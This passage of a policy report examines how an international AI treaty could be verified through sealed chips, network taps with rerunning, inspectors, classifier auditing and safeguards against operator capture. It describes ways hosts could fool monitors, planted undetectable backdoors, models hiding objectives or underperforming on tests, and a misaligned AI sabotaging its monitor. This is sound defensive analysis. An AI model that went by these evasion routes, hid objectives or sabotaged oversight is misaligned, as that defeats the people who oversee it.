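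3. The processor signs a claim with a secret key stored inside the enclosure. The claim can be as limited as "this model was trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP", without the exact number or any details of the model. The host can then show it to the operator.
4. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the key and other secrets. The chip can no longer sign anything, which tells the operator that something has happened. The circuit could also destroy the chip. It has no connection to the guarantee processor, so that nobody can set it off remotely.
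5. The processor must receive an update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, or it stops the chip from working.
6. The parties to the agreement watch the factories that make the processors and enclosures.

In 90 days, 1,000 H100s could perform nearly 8 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for almost eight runs prohibited under MIRI's thresholds, before a host had to accept a new rule. The parties could shorten the interval, but this would mean more work for data centres. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering permissions through a one-way data link, so that no information could leave a secure site through it.

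The features the enclosure needs depend on its purpose. If the parties want only to check claims about past work, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, and it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. If they want to guarantee how a chip will behave in future, the enclosure must disable the chip before anyone can bypass the rules, which creates a halt function that somebody could misuse. A third option is to calculate the secret key from the electrical properties of the enclosure's wall, so that damaging the wall changes those properties and destroys the key.

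AI chips are harder to protect from tampering than the small security modules that banks use. A modern chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to let out without having an opening. Chips also break, and technicians cannot repair one without opening its enclosure. A larger enclosure could hold spare chips and would be quicker to design, but each breach would free more chips. If every enclosure held a rack of 72 chips, the host in the earlier example could get its 1,000 chips by opening 14 enclosures. Inspectors would need about 270 checks, nearly as many as before, but the host could put 70 times as much effort into disguising each breach.

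In April 2025, four devices on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that the standard's current version was not written with state attackers explicitly in mind.

An enclosure's protection depends on how much money and time it takes to defeat each additional one, which Petrie and Aarne say is difficult to estimate. If a state spent $100 million finding a method that then cost $100 per chip, the enclosures would barely slow it down. If each chip instead took a skilled technician a week, opening 1,000 would take 20 technicians about a year. The host would have to do this on camera, without missing signals and without any of the technicians telling anyone.

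### What a signature proves

A signature shows which device produced a reading and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the device was measuring the right thing. Petrie and Aarne propose combining several sources, such as memory contents, network traffic and power use, so that a host would have to falsify them all consistently. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 conference paper, explores ways to record a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides have to trust.

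Signatures can also help locate a chip. A trusted server sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip signs and returns. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. The host can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer. The proof fails if someone extracts the chip's key, because another device could then answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting that key the main security issue for this method.

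### Inspectors and employees

Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often replace technology that is not ready. If chips cannot report their own location, inspectors can visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras. The host has to allow this and may worry about spying. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the inspected country have accompanied inspectors continuously, and Baker and colleagues suggest that something similar could work here.

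MIRI's draft agreement (Scher et al.) has a useful rule for cases where neither method is good enough. The host would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Verifying that a chip is idle is much easier than verifying what a busy chip is doing. The rule also gives hosts a reason to help develop better equipment, since they would bear the cost of the idle chips.

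Employees are another safeguard because they may know about interference that no sensor can detect. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with contributing to its Gemini models. Suppose each person on a secret project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it is then about 94% for a project with 287 people and about 18% for one with 20. A careful state would keep the group small, choose loyal people and watch them closely, so the real chance could be much lower.

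Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet in private with every employee, so that a meeting would not identify anyone as a whistleblower. Employees could also see some of their employer's declarations and would know if these were false. Employees would help protect the hardware too. According to one interviewee, a change to an existing chip design normally leaves a paper trail, and many people at the manufacturer learn of it.

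### Protecting the software that judges

A host could leave the sensors alone and interfere with the software that interprets their data. Baker and colleagues recommend four steps for every part of the system, from the judging program down to the chips it runs on. For each part, the makers disclose the design, the parties confirm that the installed version matches it, experts search it for flaws, and the makers repair what they find. For software, the second step can rely on secure boot, a feature that lets a computer start only with approved code. For chips, inspectors can remove the layers one at a time and use a microscope to compare them with the published design. This is expensive and destroys the chips, but inspecting a random sample may be enough.

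A narrow monitor would be much easier to protect from tampering because it needs far less code than a general-purpose operating system. Linux, for example, has millions of lines of code, and people have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Some hypervisors, the programs that keep different users of one computer apart, have only tens of thousands of lines. Experts might be able to prove mathematically that code this short does what its specification requires.

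Another reason to protect the training data is that hosts would supply many of the examples from which a classifier learns, since only hosts run large AI jobs. The classifier in the earlier example learned by accident to detect a cooling system, and a host that could choose the examples might cause a similar error deliberately. The parties should record where each example came from, limit the share that any one host supplies and keep their own private test sets.

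The parties can also repeat the training. If they agree on the data, the code and the random numbers, each can train the classifier on its own computers and compare the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The comparison might have to allow for small differences between computers. Retraining a small classifier takes little computing power, far less than a large general model would need. Once the parties agreed on the weights, they would sign them, and the monitor's computers would accept no others.

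Publishing the monitor's weights would let hosts check them for hidden functions, but a host with a copy could also privately test whether a disguised job would pass. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of a verification system and keeping others confidential. A monitor's operator could sensibly publish the software and hide the inspection schedule, including which sites inspectors will visit and which chips they will take. Hosts can't plan around those choices if they are random and have not yet been made.

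Updates deserve the most care, because one bad update could undo all the other precautions. In Petrie and Aarne's design, a device installs an update only if enough of the designated parties have signed it. Devices can reject older versions, so that a host cannot bring back a fixed flaw. The parties might want a permanent minimum set of permissions that no update could remove, as a guarantee to hosts, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a flaw in that minimum version would then be impossible to repair without the hosts' cooperation.

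### Which attackers should it withstand?

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels in a 2024 report on preventing the theft of AI models' weights. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and Level 2 is meant to stop professionals looking for easy opportunities. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, Level 4 covers the ordinary operations of leading state agencies, and Level 5 covers those agencies' top-priority operations. A top-priority operation could have about 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, according to the description that Scher and Thiergart quote.

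These levels assume that the owner of a building wants its security to work. A data centre could meet Level 5 against foreign spies and still give the operator no protection from the host. The levels are more useful for the operator's own premises, which would hold signing keys, classifier weights and data from every host. If the hosts include the United States and China, those premises need Level 5, because both countries are among the attackers that Level 5 is meant to stop.

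An international body may find it difficult to secure the monitor against determined states. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that preventing such states from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help. An international body has no government of its own, and any state that helped would learn a lot about the defences.

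MIRI's draft would vary the protection methods according to how likely a site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. A small cloud company in a country without a large intelligence service could reasonably have simpler seals than a military laboratory.

### What is ready, and at what cost?

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the technology for each measure. Inspections, continuous monitoring of data centres, tracking of chip shipments and whistleblower programmes all received "high", meaning no technological hurdles remain. Controls built into hardware, monitoring by software and automated auditors received "low", meaning they lack even working prototypes or important aspects are still undefined. The low grade for hardware is slightly harsh, since Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures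 power use. Overall, methods that rely on people are ready, but most of those that rely on sealed machines are not.

| Part | Estimate | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure for existing chips | 1 to 3 years | Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 |
| Working flexHEG from an outside team | $10 million to $100 million; deployment in 2 to 4 years if it fits existing hardware easily | Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 |
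| FlexHEG built into new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years until older chips stop mattering for leading AI | Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 |
| Tamper resistance against the strongest states | 18 months to 4 years | *AI Security Priorities*, July 2026 |
| Replacing 4 million H100s | $120 billion | Baker and colleagues, July 2025 |

These are rough guesses, and the dates are already slipping. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a wave of new data centres. *AI Security Priorities* estimated in July 2026 that a complete tamper-resistant chip module was probably several years from production. If a manufacturer started work on built-in flexHEGs in January 2027, the older chips would stop mattering between late 2030 and late 2034.

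The research is cheap. Petrie and Aarne's four main projects add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years of work. Yet Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for all hardware-based mechanisms in 2025. Spending more now could avoid much larger costs later if it meant new chips did not need replacing.

An agreement in 2029, the date in Plan A, would therefore probably begin with inspectors, cameras and seals, and add sealed chips as they became available. Politics could cause further delays. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, assesses technical feasibility but not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

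### What if the host has very capable AI?

Scher and Thiergart think that most verification methods could fail against a host with highly capable AI. People are designing these methods for a world in which only a few organisations can assign 1,000 experts to one operation. A state with AIs that match or exceed human experts might assign 100,000 such AIs. They could find weaknesses in cryptography, or new ways to make advanced chips outside the supply chain that the monitor watches. Defenders could use AI as well, but they cannot quickly replace hardware, and a misaligned AI might sabotage the monitor it is meant to protect. Scher and Thiergart conclude that trying now to design a system that could withstand superintelligence is probably futile.

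That conclusion does less damage to MIRI's agreement than to Plan A, because MIRI's agreement is meant to prevent any host from having such an AI. The monitor would have to withstand the AIs that existed when the parties signed, and any improvements hosts could make to them within the rules. Delay makes this harder. Under Plan A, the two governments would gradually raise the limit on AI capabilities, and each increase would give hosts a better tool for defeating the monitor.

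The layers would weaken at different rates. AI could reduce the number of people a secret project needs, and so the number who might report it. It could also find software flaws faster, though defenders could use it to find and repair the same flaws. Physical interference would probably remain difficult for longer, because somebody or something still has to open the enclosures, and a clever plan does not change which ones inspectors pick at random.

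The parties could refuse to raise the ceiling until AIs at the new level had tried to defeat the monitor and failed. But a host could train its model to do badly on the test, and Petrie and colleagues call making tests robust against this a very difficult open problem. A state that found a weakness would also be tempted to keep it secret and use it later. Baker and colleagues propose that every party use the same designs. This would reduce the temptation, because the state's own equipment would have the same flaw and a rival's AI might find it too.

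## How could outsiders check what it does?

Even if every party used the same equipment, each would still have to accept a device in its own data centres that reports to somebody else. The host must be sure that the device reveals no more than agreed, because it sits close to trade secrets, customers' messages and perhaps military work, and the host will suspect spying if the operator builds it. The operator must be sure that the device reports truthfully, and will doubt this if the host builds it. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call the underlying conflict the transparency-security tradeoff. The openness that would prove a state's compliance may also make that state less secure, and they consider this the central political obstacle to some agreements on AI.

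Governments and companies that do not run the monitor need to audit the hardware that collects evidence, the AI model that judges it, and the record of what the operator then decided. Even if the hardware collects accurate evidence, the monitor is of little use if the model overlooks one country or officials can delete its alarms.

### Hardware that neither side has to trust

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. An inspector may want to confirm that a container holds weapons-grade plutonium, but the host will not share the full measurements because they could reveal how the warhead works. Engineers can put an information barrier between the detector and the inspector, which is a computer that takes in the whole measurement and shows only a green or red light. The United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, jointly built a prototype.

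An AI monitor could answer equally narrow questions, such as whether a job stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP. Each yes or no reveals at most one bit, so an operator that asked 1,000 questions a year would learn at most 1,000 bits. That is far too little to copy a model, but a cleverly chosen series of questions might be enough to steal an idea, so the parties should fix the questions in advance. They should also limit faults. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on checking AI computing between rival states, even a deliberately triggered fault could pass one bit to the operator.

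Joint design removes some of the suspicion, but it does not prove that the installed device matches the plans. Dismantling a random sample can help, as it can with chips. Suppose the maker delivers ten devices that are meant to be identical, and the other side picks one at random to install and dismantles the other nine. A maker who had tampered with one of the ten would have a 90% chance of being caught.

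Dismantling works well for checking simple parts, but it can miss changes to chips. Researchers have altered a chip's behaviour by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* reports that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

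Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes a scheme that needs a network tap both parties trust, and for that reason calls taps a critical point of failure for both. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that avoids this problem. Each side relies on its own processors and checks the other's. The parts that both must trust are passive optical components, such as splitters, which divide the light in a fibre into two identical copies and contain no logic that anyone could corrupt.

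For example, the operator's device might send its reports out through a fibre. A splitter gives the host a copy of everything that leaves, so the host can recalculate the reports and confirm that nothing else was sent. The device could still hide signals in the timing or colour of the light, so the host's own equipment receives each message and retransmits it. The host could change a message at this step, so a second splitter returns a copy of the forwarded message to the operator's device, which compares it with the original.

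If this works, it removes a serious obstacle, the need for a data centre that all parties trust. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that rerunning a host's work would require one, which they called "a tall order". Harack and colleagues would also build such a centre, though they think serious effort could make their scheme possible within a few years. The newer approach relies less on securing chips and more on securing buildings. Guards and cameras have to ensure that no cable or radio link bypasses the device, a problem that Cankaya and colleagues leave to others. Buildings are easier to inspect than chips, but nobody has yet tested the complete design against a capable attacker.

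### Recording traffic and rerunning a sample

In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, every cable between a monitored data centre and the outside world runs through a network tap. The tap sits just inside the point where the building's equipment decrypts incoming messages, so when a customer sends a question to a language model, the tap records the question and later the model's reply. It also overwrites the parts of each message that have no fixed content, such as certain identification numbers, because a host could hide information in them. Outsiders could hijack connections if the replacement numbers were predictable, so the two sides generate them together with a digital coin flip that neither controls.

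The tap then calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. Changing one letter of the reply would change the hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the reply. The operator receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the data. If the host later altered a reply, it would no longer match its hash. Engineers still have to decide what to hash. *Network Traffic Hashing*, from Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm working on such taps, lists options that range from every bit on the cable to the reconstructed contents of the messages.

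Later, the operator picks some hashes at random, and the host has to send the matching data to a separate, guarded computing facility. A computer there checks that the data produce the same hash, gives the recorded question to a copy of the declared model, and generates the reply again. The operator does not have to trust the fast AI chips that regenerate the reply, because a small, simple computer can give them the question and withhold the host's claimed reply, so a corrupted chip would have no answer to copy.

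The last step is to compare the two replies. They may differ slightly even if the host is honest, because AI chips can add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the rounding. To allow for this, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares the host's output, one word fragment at a time, with the predictions of a trusted reference copy. The host could also record whatever affects the rounding, so that the rerun matches exactly. During ordinary use, the only such factor that keeps changing is the number of requests the chips process together, so the host would have to keep recording just that number.

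The number of checks needed depends on how much cheating the operator wants to rule out, not on how much traffic there is. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a host that misreported 0.1% of its records. A prohibited training run could be less than 0.1% of a site's work. A site with 100,000 H100s, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, does about 3 × 10²⁷ operations a year, so a run at MIRI's strict threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would be about 0.03% of the total. If the host passed the run off as ordinary jobs, and inspectors chose jobs in proportion to the computing declared for each, they would need about 9,500 checks a year, or 26 a day, for a 95% chance of picking part of it. Spreading the run over a year instead of finishing it in an afternoon wouldn't change this, because the number of operations is the same. For runs of 10²² FLOP,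 inspectors would need about 2,600 checks a day.

Some mismatches will have innocent causes. A cosmic ray can flip a bit, and the checking software can misjudge an unusual case. If one check in 1,000 failed for such reasons, 9,500 checks a year would produce about ten false alarms. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends running trials to find the typical faults and agreeing on a procedure in which the host discloses more and more information until the parties can tell an error from a deception. Without that procedure, a cheating host could blame every mismatch on a malfunction.

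A tap at the edge of the building also cannot show what the chips do between messages, so a host could train a prohibited model and keep it inside. Baker and colleagues thought taps on individual chips would be very difficult to add, because the chips' connections carry terabytes a second. Connections between servers carry about a tenth as much data or less and have more open specifications, but tapping them would reveal less about what the chips are doing.

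Another remedy is to erase whatever a hidden job has stored. The operator makes the host fill its memory with unpredictable numbers, then demands randomly chosen ones back too quickly for the host to recalculate them. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, which extrapolates from tests on Nvidia's H200 chips, estimates that wiping the newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mostly because disks are slow. Without the disks, a GB200 compute tray would take about 43 minutes. Both figures are corrected, because the firm's first calculation left out part of a security requirement. A weekly wipe would therefore take up 14% of a site's working time with disks and 0.4% without them, which is a strong reason to keep disks out of the monitored machines.

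Cryptography might eventually make the guarded facility unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, a host could prove that a particular model produced a particular reply without revealing the model's weights. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* bases its estimate of the computation required on a published system that takes about 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single reply from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 100 chips from a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the operator could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's replies were false. A model 100 times larger might need ten times as much computation per proof, which would still be feasible. However, today's standard systems require the host to publish the model's architecture, which many developers would refuse to do.

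### Two early trials

Two companies are trying to build working equipment from these ideas. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says the firm is building a pilot that uses network taps and the DiFR comparison on a rack of H200s. It gives no results, so the memory tests remain Amodo's most useful measurements.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a separate project in much more detail. Lucid, a startup, is fitting equipment to two servers with eight H100 chips each at a government-funded research institute, where the chips will continue to do ordinary work. The equipment is meant to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they are running. The institute's experts will try to defeat it, and Lucid will not see their test plan in advance. Before testing starts,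 the two sides have to agree on how to publish the results, including failures.

The project is due to last 18 months and has published no results. Its targets include detecting any unauthorised movement of the chips and estimating how much computing they do from their power use, with an error of at most 10%. That would be a respectable result for 16 chips, but at a site with 100,000 H100s, a host able to keep the estimate 10% too low could hide the computing of 10,000 chips, enough to reach MIRI's strict threshold in about 28 hours. Power readings would therefore need support from other evidence.

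Lucid Computing's first version records general information about network traffic but not the contents, and Lucid plans to develop the rerunning of jobs later, so this version does not test the tap-and-rerun method. Lucid describes scaling up from two servers to 100,000 chips as unsolved, and says the result will not be good enough for a treaty. It also reports that Amodo's review of the field rated the security of the rerunning facility, tap installation and physical security as "not on track", and found that nobody had started adversarial tests of rerunning. The independent attackers may therefore be the most valuable part of Lucid's plan, since designers are poor judges of their own security.

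### Auditing the model that judges

A biased classifier can reach a wrong verdict even from genuine data. Testing the classifier on many jobs would catch most ordinary mistakes, such as reacting to one country's cooling systems, because these affect many jobs at once. It might not catch a flaw that the developers hid on purpose.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can give it a hidden behaviour that appears only for inputs prepared with a secret key. Without the key, no practical amount of testing can distinguish the altered classifier from an unaltered one. Outsiders therefore cannot certify, by testing alone, that a classifier one party trained in private has no hidden behaviour. For certain simple networks, the alteration is undetectable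 even if examiners can read every weight. The proof does not show that such behaviours are common, or that every kind of model can conceal them from an examiner with full access.

Outsiders can recover much of the lost assurance by checking how the classifier was made. This is easiest when people can read the model. A points system with 20 inputs has only 20 weights, and outsiders could prove, for example, that adding unregistered chips never lowers a site's score. A small neural network is not good enough, since Goldwasser and colleagues hid behaviours from examiners with full access in networks with a single hidden layer. A points system would probably miss some disguised jobs that a network would catch, but inspectors can make up for some of that with other evidence.

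If the parties do want a neural network, retraining it from agreed data and code protects it from tampering by hosts and also gives the parties some protection from its developers. In the constructions that survive full inspection, the dishonest trainer follows the normal procedure and manipulates only the random numbers used in training. The parties should therefore generate those numbers together, with the same kind of coin flip that the tap uses.

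Retraining would not expose a flaw that came from the training examples, because every party would reproduce it. Two rival parties could each train a classifier on examples they had collected themselves, and inspectors could look at any job that either classifier flagged, so a host would have to fool both. In the earlier example of a million jobs a year, false alarms would rise from about 1,000 to at most 2,000, which inspectors could still handle.

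These methods mostly fail if the operator replaces the classifier with a general language model, which has billions of weights and costs far more to retrain. Auditors then have to search for hidden objectives, and their record is mixed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then gave it to four teams who did not know this. Three teams discovered the objective. The fourth failed, but it could only question the model and had no access to its weights or training data. Later that year, Anthropic reported that an AI agent solved the same problem in 13% of attempts, or 42% when it combined many parallel investigations.

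For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with planted behaviours that the models did not admit to when asked. Auditing tools that worked well alone often helped an AI investigator less than expected, and additional training against confession made the behaviours harder to find. A state that wanted to plant an objective in the monitor would presumably try harder than researchers building a fair test. An audit of a general model is therefore mainly useful for finding problems, and a clean result should not be a reason to give the model any power to act. If the operator uses a general model, it should give outside auditors the weights and training data, since auditors who could only ask the model questions would be in the same position as the team that failed.

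### Auditing the decisions

Even with sound hardware and a sound classifier, the operator's staff could ignore an alarm. Outsiders need a record of every alarm, how the staff responded and who approved the response. Lucid plans to produce signed receipts that each contain a hash of the previous one. Altering an old receipt would change every later hash, so anyone with a recent copy would notice. The operator could still rewrite the whole chain if it had the only copy, so it should send every party the latest hash each day, which reveals nothing about the hosts.

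A complete chain could still contain false entries. Outsiders can check for these with the method used for the tap. They require the operator to commit to the classifier's inputs and scores, then rerun a random sample. This takes little compute for a narrow classifier.

Random samples are much better at finding repeated mistakes than a single favour. If the staff wrongly dismissed one alarm in ten, auditors who checked 30 alarms at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one wrong dismissal. If the staff dismissed a single alarm out of 1,010 to protect a friendly government, the same check would have a 3% chance of finding it. Auditors should therefore review every dismissal, which in this example means about 20 a week.

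None of this would expose an alarm that the operator suppressed before it reached the record. The parties could test for suppression by arranging a harmless job that technically breaks a rule, with one host's consent. If the job did not appear in the record within the agreed time, the auditors would know that either the detector or the staff had failed. They would have to keep the tests secret from the operator and make sure that nobody was sanctioned over them.

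### Should the monitor's rules be public?

Publishing information about the monitor helps both auditors and evaders, but the balance differs for each part. The list of violations has to be public so that hosts can comply, and device designs should usually be public so that independent experts can look for flaws. Harack and colleagues include "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their recommended practices.

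The classifier is the difficult part to share, because a host with a copy could privately test ways to disguise its activity. Without a copy, it would have to test them on the real monitor. If each attempt independently had a 20% chance of exposure, the chance of being exposed at least once in ten attempts would be 89%.

That is a real benefit, but secrecy would not provide it against the hosts most able to evade the monitor. The United States and China, which would run MIRI's agreement at first, would also have the most chips and the most skill at evasion. Neither would accept a classifier it could not examine, so both would have copies. Secrecy would then mainly affect smaller countries and independent researchers, who have fewer means of evading the monitor and might find its flaws. The parties to the agreement should publish the classifier unless they have a particular reason not to,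 and design the monitor on the assumption that the strongest hosts have it.

Besides the inspection schedule, new analysis software can also surprise a host, because the host cannot rehearse against software that nobody has written yet. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes that the operator re-examine old traffic years later with better tools, which is possible because the tap commits the host to its records at the time. The host would have to store its data for as long as the agreement required, and any disguise would have to survive every future method of analysis.

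Whether this deters cheating depends on how long the host thinks it needs to escape detection. The draft borrows from cryptography the rule that cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for being caught, exceeds the expected gain. Later discovery would be a serious threat to a company that wanted a slightly better product, or to a government that expected to need its trading partners in five years. It would matter much less to a government that expected a secret superintelligence project to succeed within months. Against such a government, the monitor would have to rely on the checks it can make at the time.

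## How could its operators or one state be kept from taking it over?

An operator can misuse a monitor even if its sensors are accurate and its records are complete. Capture can take four forms. An employee might use the monitor to spy on someone for private reasons. Officials might legally extend it to purposes its founders never discussed. The state that builds or hosts the equipment might take control of it. Whoever trains the software might make it secretly loyal to one person or government. The first three have happened with older systems of surveillance and inspection, but secret loyalties in software are still mostly a concern for the future.

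### Employees who misuse their access

In September 2013, George Ellard, the inspector general of the US National Security Agency (NSA), told Senator Charles Grassley of 12 confirmed cases since the start of 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's interception systems. On his first day with access, one man searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. Another had listened to the phone calls of foreign women for about five years, until a woman he was seeing suspected he was listening to her calls.

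The NSA's 12 known cases in a decade are a minimum, because several came to light only because the employee confessed. Twelve is not many for an agency with about 40,000 employees, but if the NSA caught one case in ten, the true number would be about 120. Nobody outside the agency knows what fraction it caught.

Accidents were far more common. An internal audit from May 2012, which the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked, counted 2,776 breaches of the privacy rules in a year, most of them unintended. In an earlier incident, a programming error confused Washington's area code, 202, with Egypt's country code, 20, and the agency collected a large number of calls from Washington. The agency's oversight staff never received the review of that error.

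How tempted employees are to misuse a monitor depends on what data it holds. Turchin's AI Police would watch researchers and perhaps their social networks, so a jealous employee could use it to spy on a partner, which a register of chips would not allow. In a chip-based monitor, employees would be more likely to sell the inspection schedule to a host, or a host's trade secrets to its rival. The operator can make this harder by requiring two employees, paired at random, for every search of a host's records, and by logging each search in a chain of receipts that outsiders also hold. If one employee in 1,000 were willing to misuse the system, only about one pair in a million would consist of two such people.

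These measures depend on the organisation wanting to catch its own wrongdoers, and Turchin doubts that governments always do. He uses Moisés Naím's term "mafia state" for governments whose officials keep the profits of risky decisions and leave the losses to everyone else. Such governments care mainly about survival and short-term profit, which makes their strategic decisions worse. If officials like those ran the monitor, they might sell exemptions, and the supervisors would have no reason to read the log. The people who read it should therefore work for someone outside the organisation.

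### Powers that widen

Function creep rarely requires anyone to break a rule. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the US Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI ask the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. In 2006, government lawyers persuaded the court that the phone records of millions of Americans were all "relevant" because investigators might later need to search any of them. The NSA then collected the records in bulk for nine years.

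The public learned about the programme from Snowden's leaks in June 2013. The following January, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised the programme, and the next month Congress passed a law to end it.

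Section 215 had an expiry date, but Congress renewed it in 2010 and 2011, while the programme was running. The public debating those renewals did not know how officials were interpreting the word "relevant". If a monitor's permissions expire every few years, the operator should also have to publish how it has interpreted and used them.

A worldwide register of data centres and their customers would be useful for many things besides preventing superintelligence, such as collecting taxes, enforcing sanctions and finding copyright violations. Some of these uses would be popular, and each would cost little once the sensors were in place. Legal limits on the monitor's purpose will therefore be under constant pressure. Limits on what it collects are safer, because if it only counts chips, its records can't be used to identify customers, however the law is reinterpreted.

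### States that supply the equipment or the staff

For decades, more than 120 governments bought encryption machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. In 2020, journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and had the machines weakened so that the two agencies could read the messages. A neutral supplier is therefore a weak guarantee against tampering, and governments have good reason to want to take devices apart to check them.

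States can also use a monitor for their own ends through the staff they lend it. The United Nations Special Commission, which searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991, relied on experts lent by governments. In early 1999, American newspapers reported, citing US officials, that American intelligence services had used the inspection teams as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and that accusation turned out to be true. The inspectors had left before the American and British bombing of December 1998, and Iraq admitted no weapons inspectors from the commission or its successor until late 2002, partly because of the espionage. When the Security Council created the successor in December 1999, it required the inspectors to be UN employees.

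### Nvidia and the location checks

The dispute over tracking Nvidia's chips shows how other countries react when one state controls the monitoring. Nvidia, an American company, sells most of the world's leading AI chips, but US export rules bar it from selling its best ones to China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips there in 2024.

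In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. On 23 July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told officials to explore the same idea. Eight days later, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. The US government had only just agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip there again. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, and claims by American AI experts that the technology for locating Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

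Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial entitled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that such features would help hackers.

The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and it had another motive for discouraging purchases, since China wants its companies to use domestic chips. But Nvidia could not prove its denial to people who did not trust it, and the American debate gave them reasons to be suspicious. Within two weeks of the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips to catch smugglers.

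Nvidia expanded its own tracking in December 2025, when it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across data centres. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Nvidia confirmed that the tool could tell which country a chip was in but did not say whether it would work against smuggling. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia went further by requiring cloud providers to join a monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence if they were based outside the United States.

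Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can only read data, but it sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will use it to verify their identity and location during inspections by the US export-control office. Within a year, an optional performance tool had become a compulsory part of one government's audits, although Congress had not yet passed a law requiring it.

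Nvidia also has a commercial interest in what the tool finds, because it sells chips to the customers it is checking. Infobae reports that in October the company called the known diversion of chips insignificant. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

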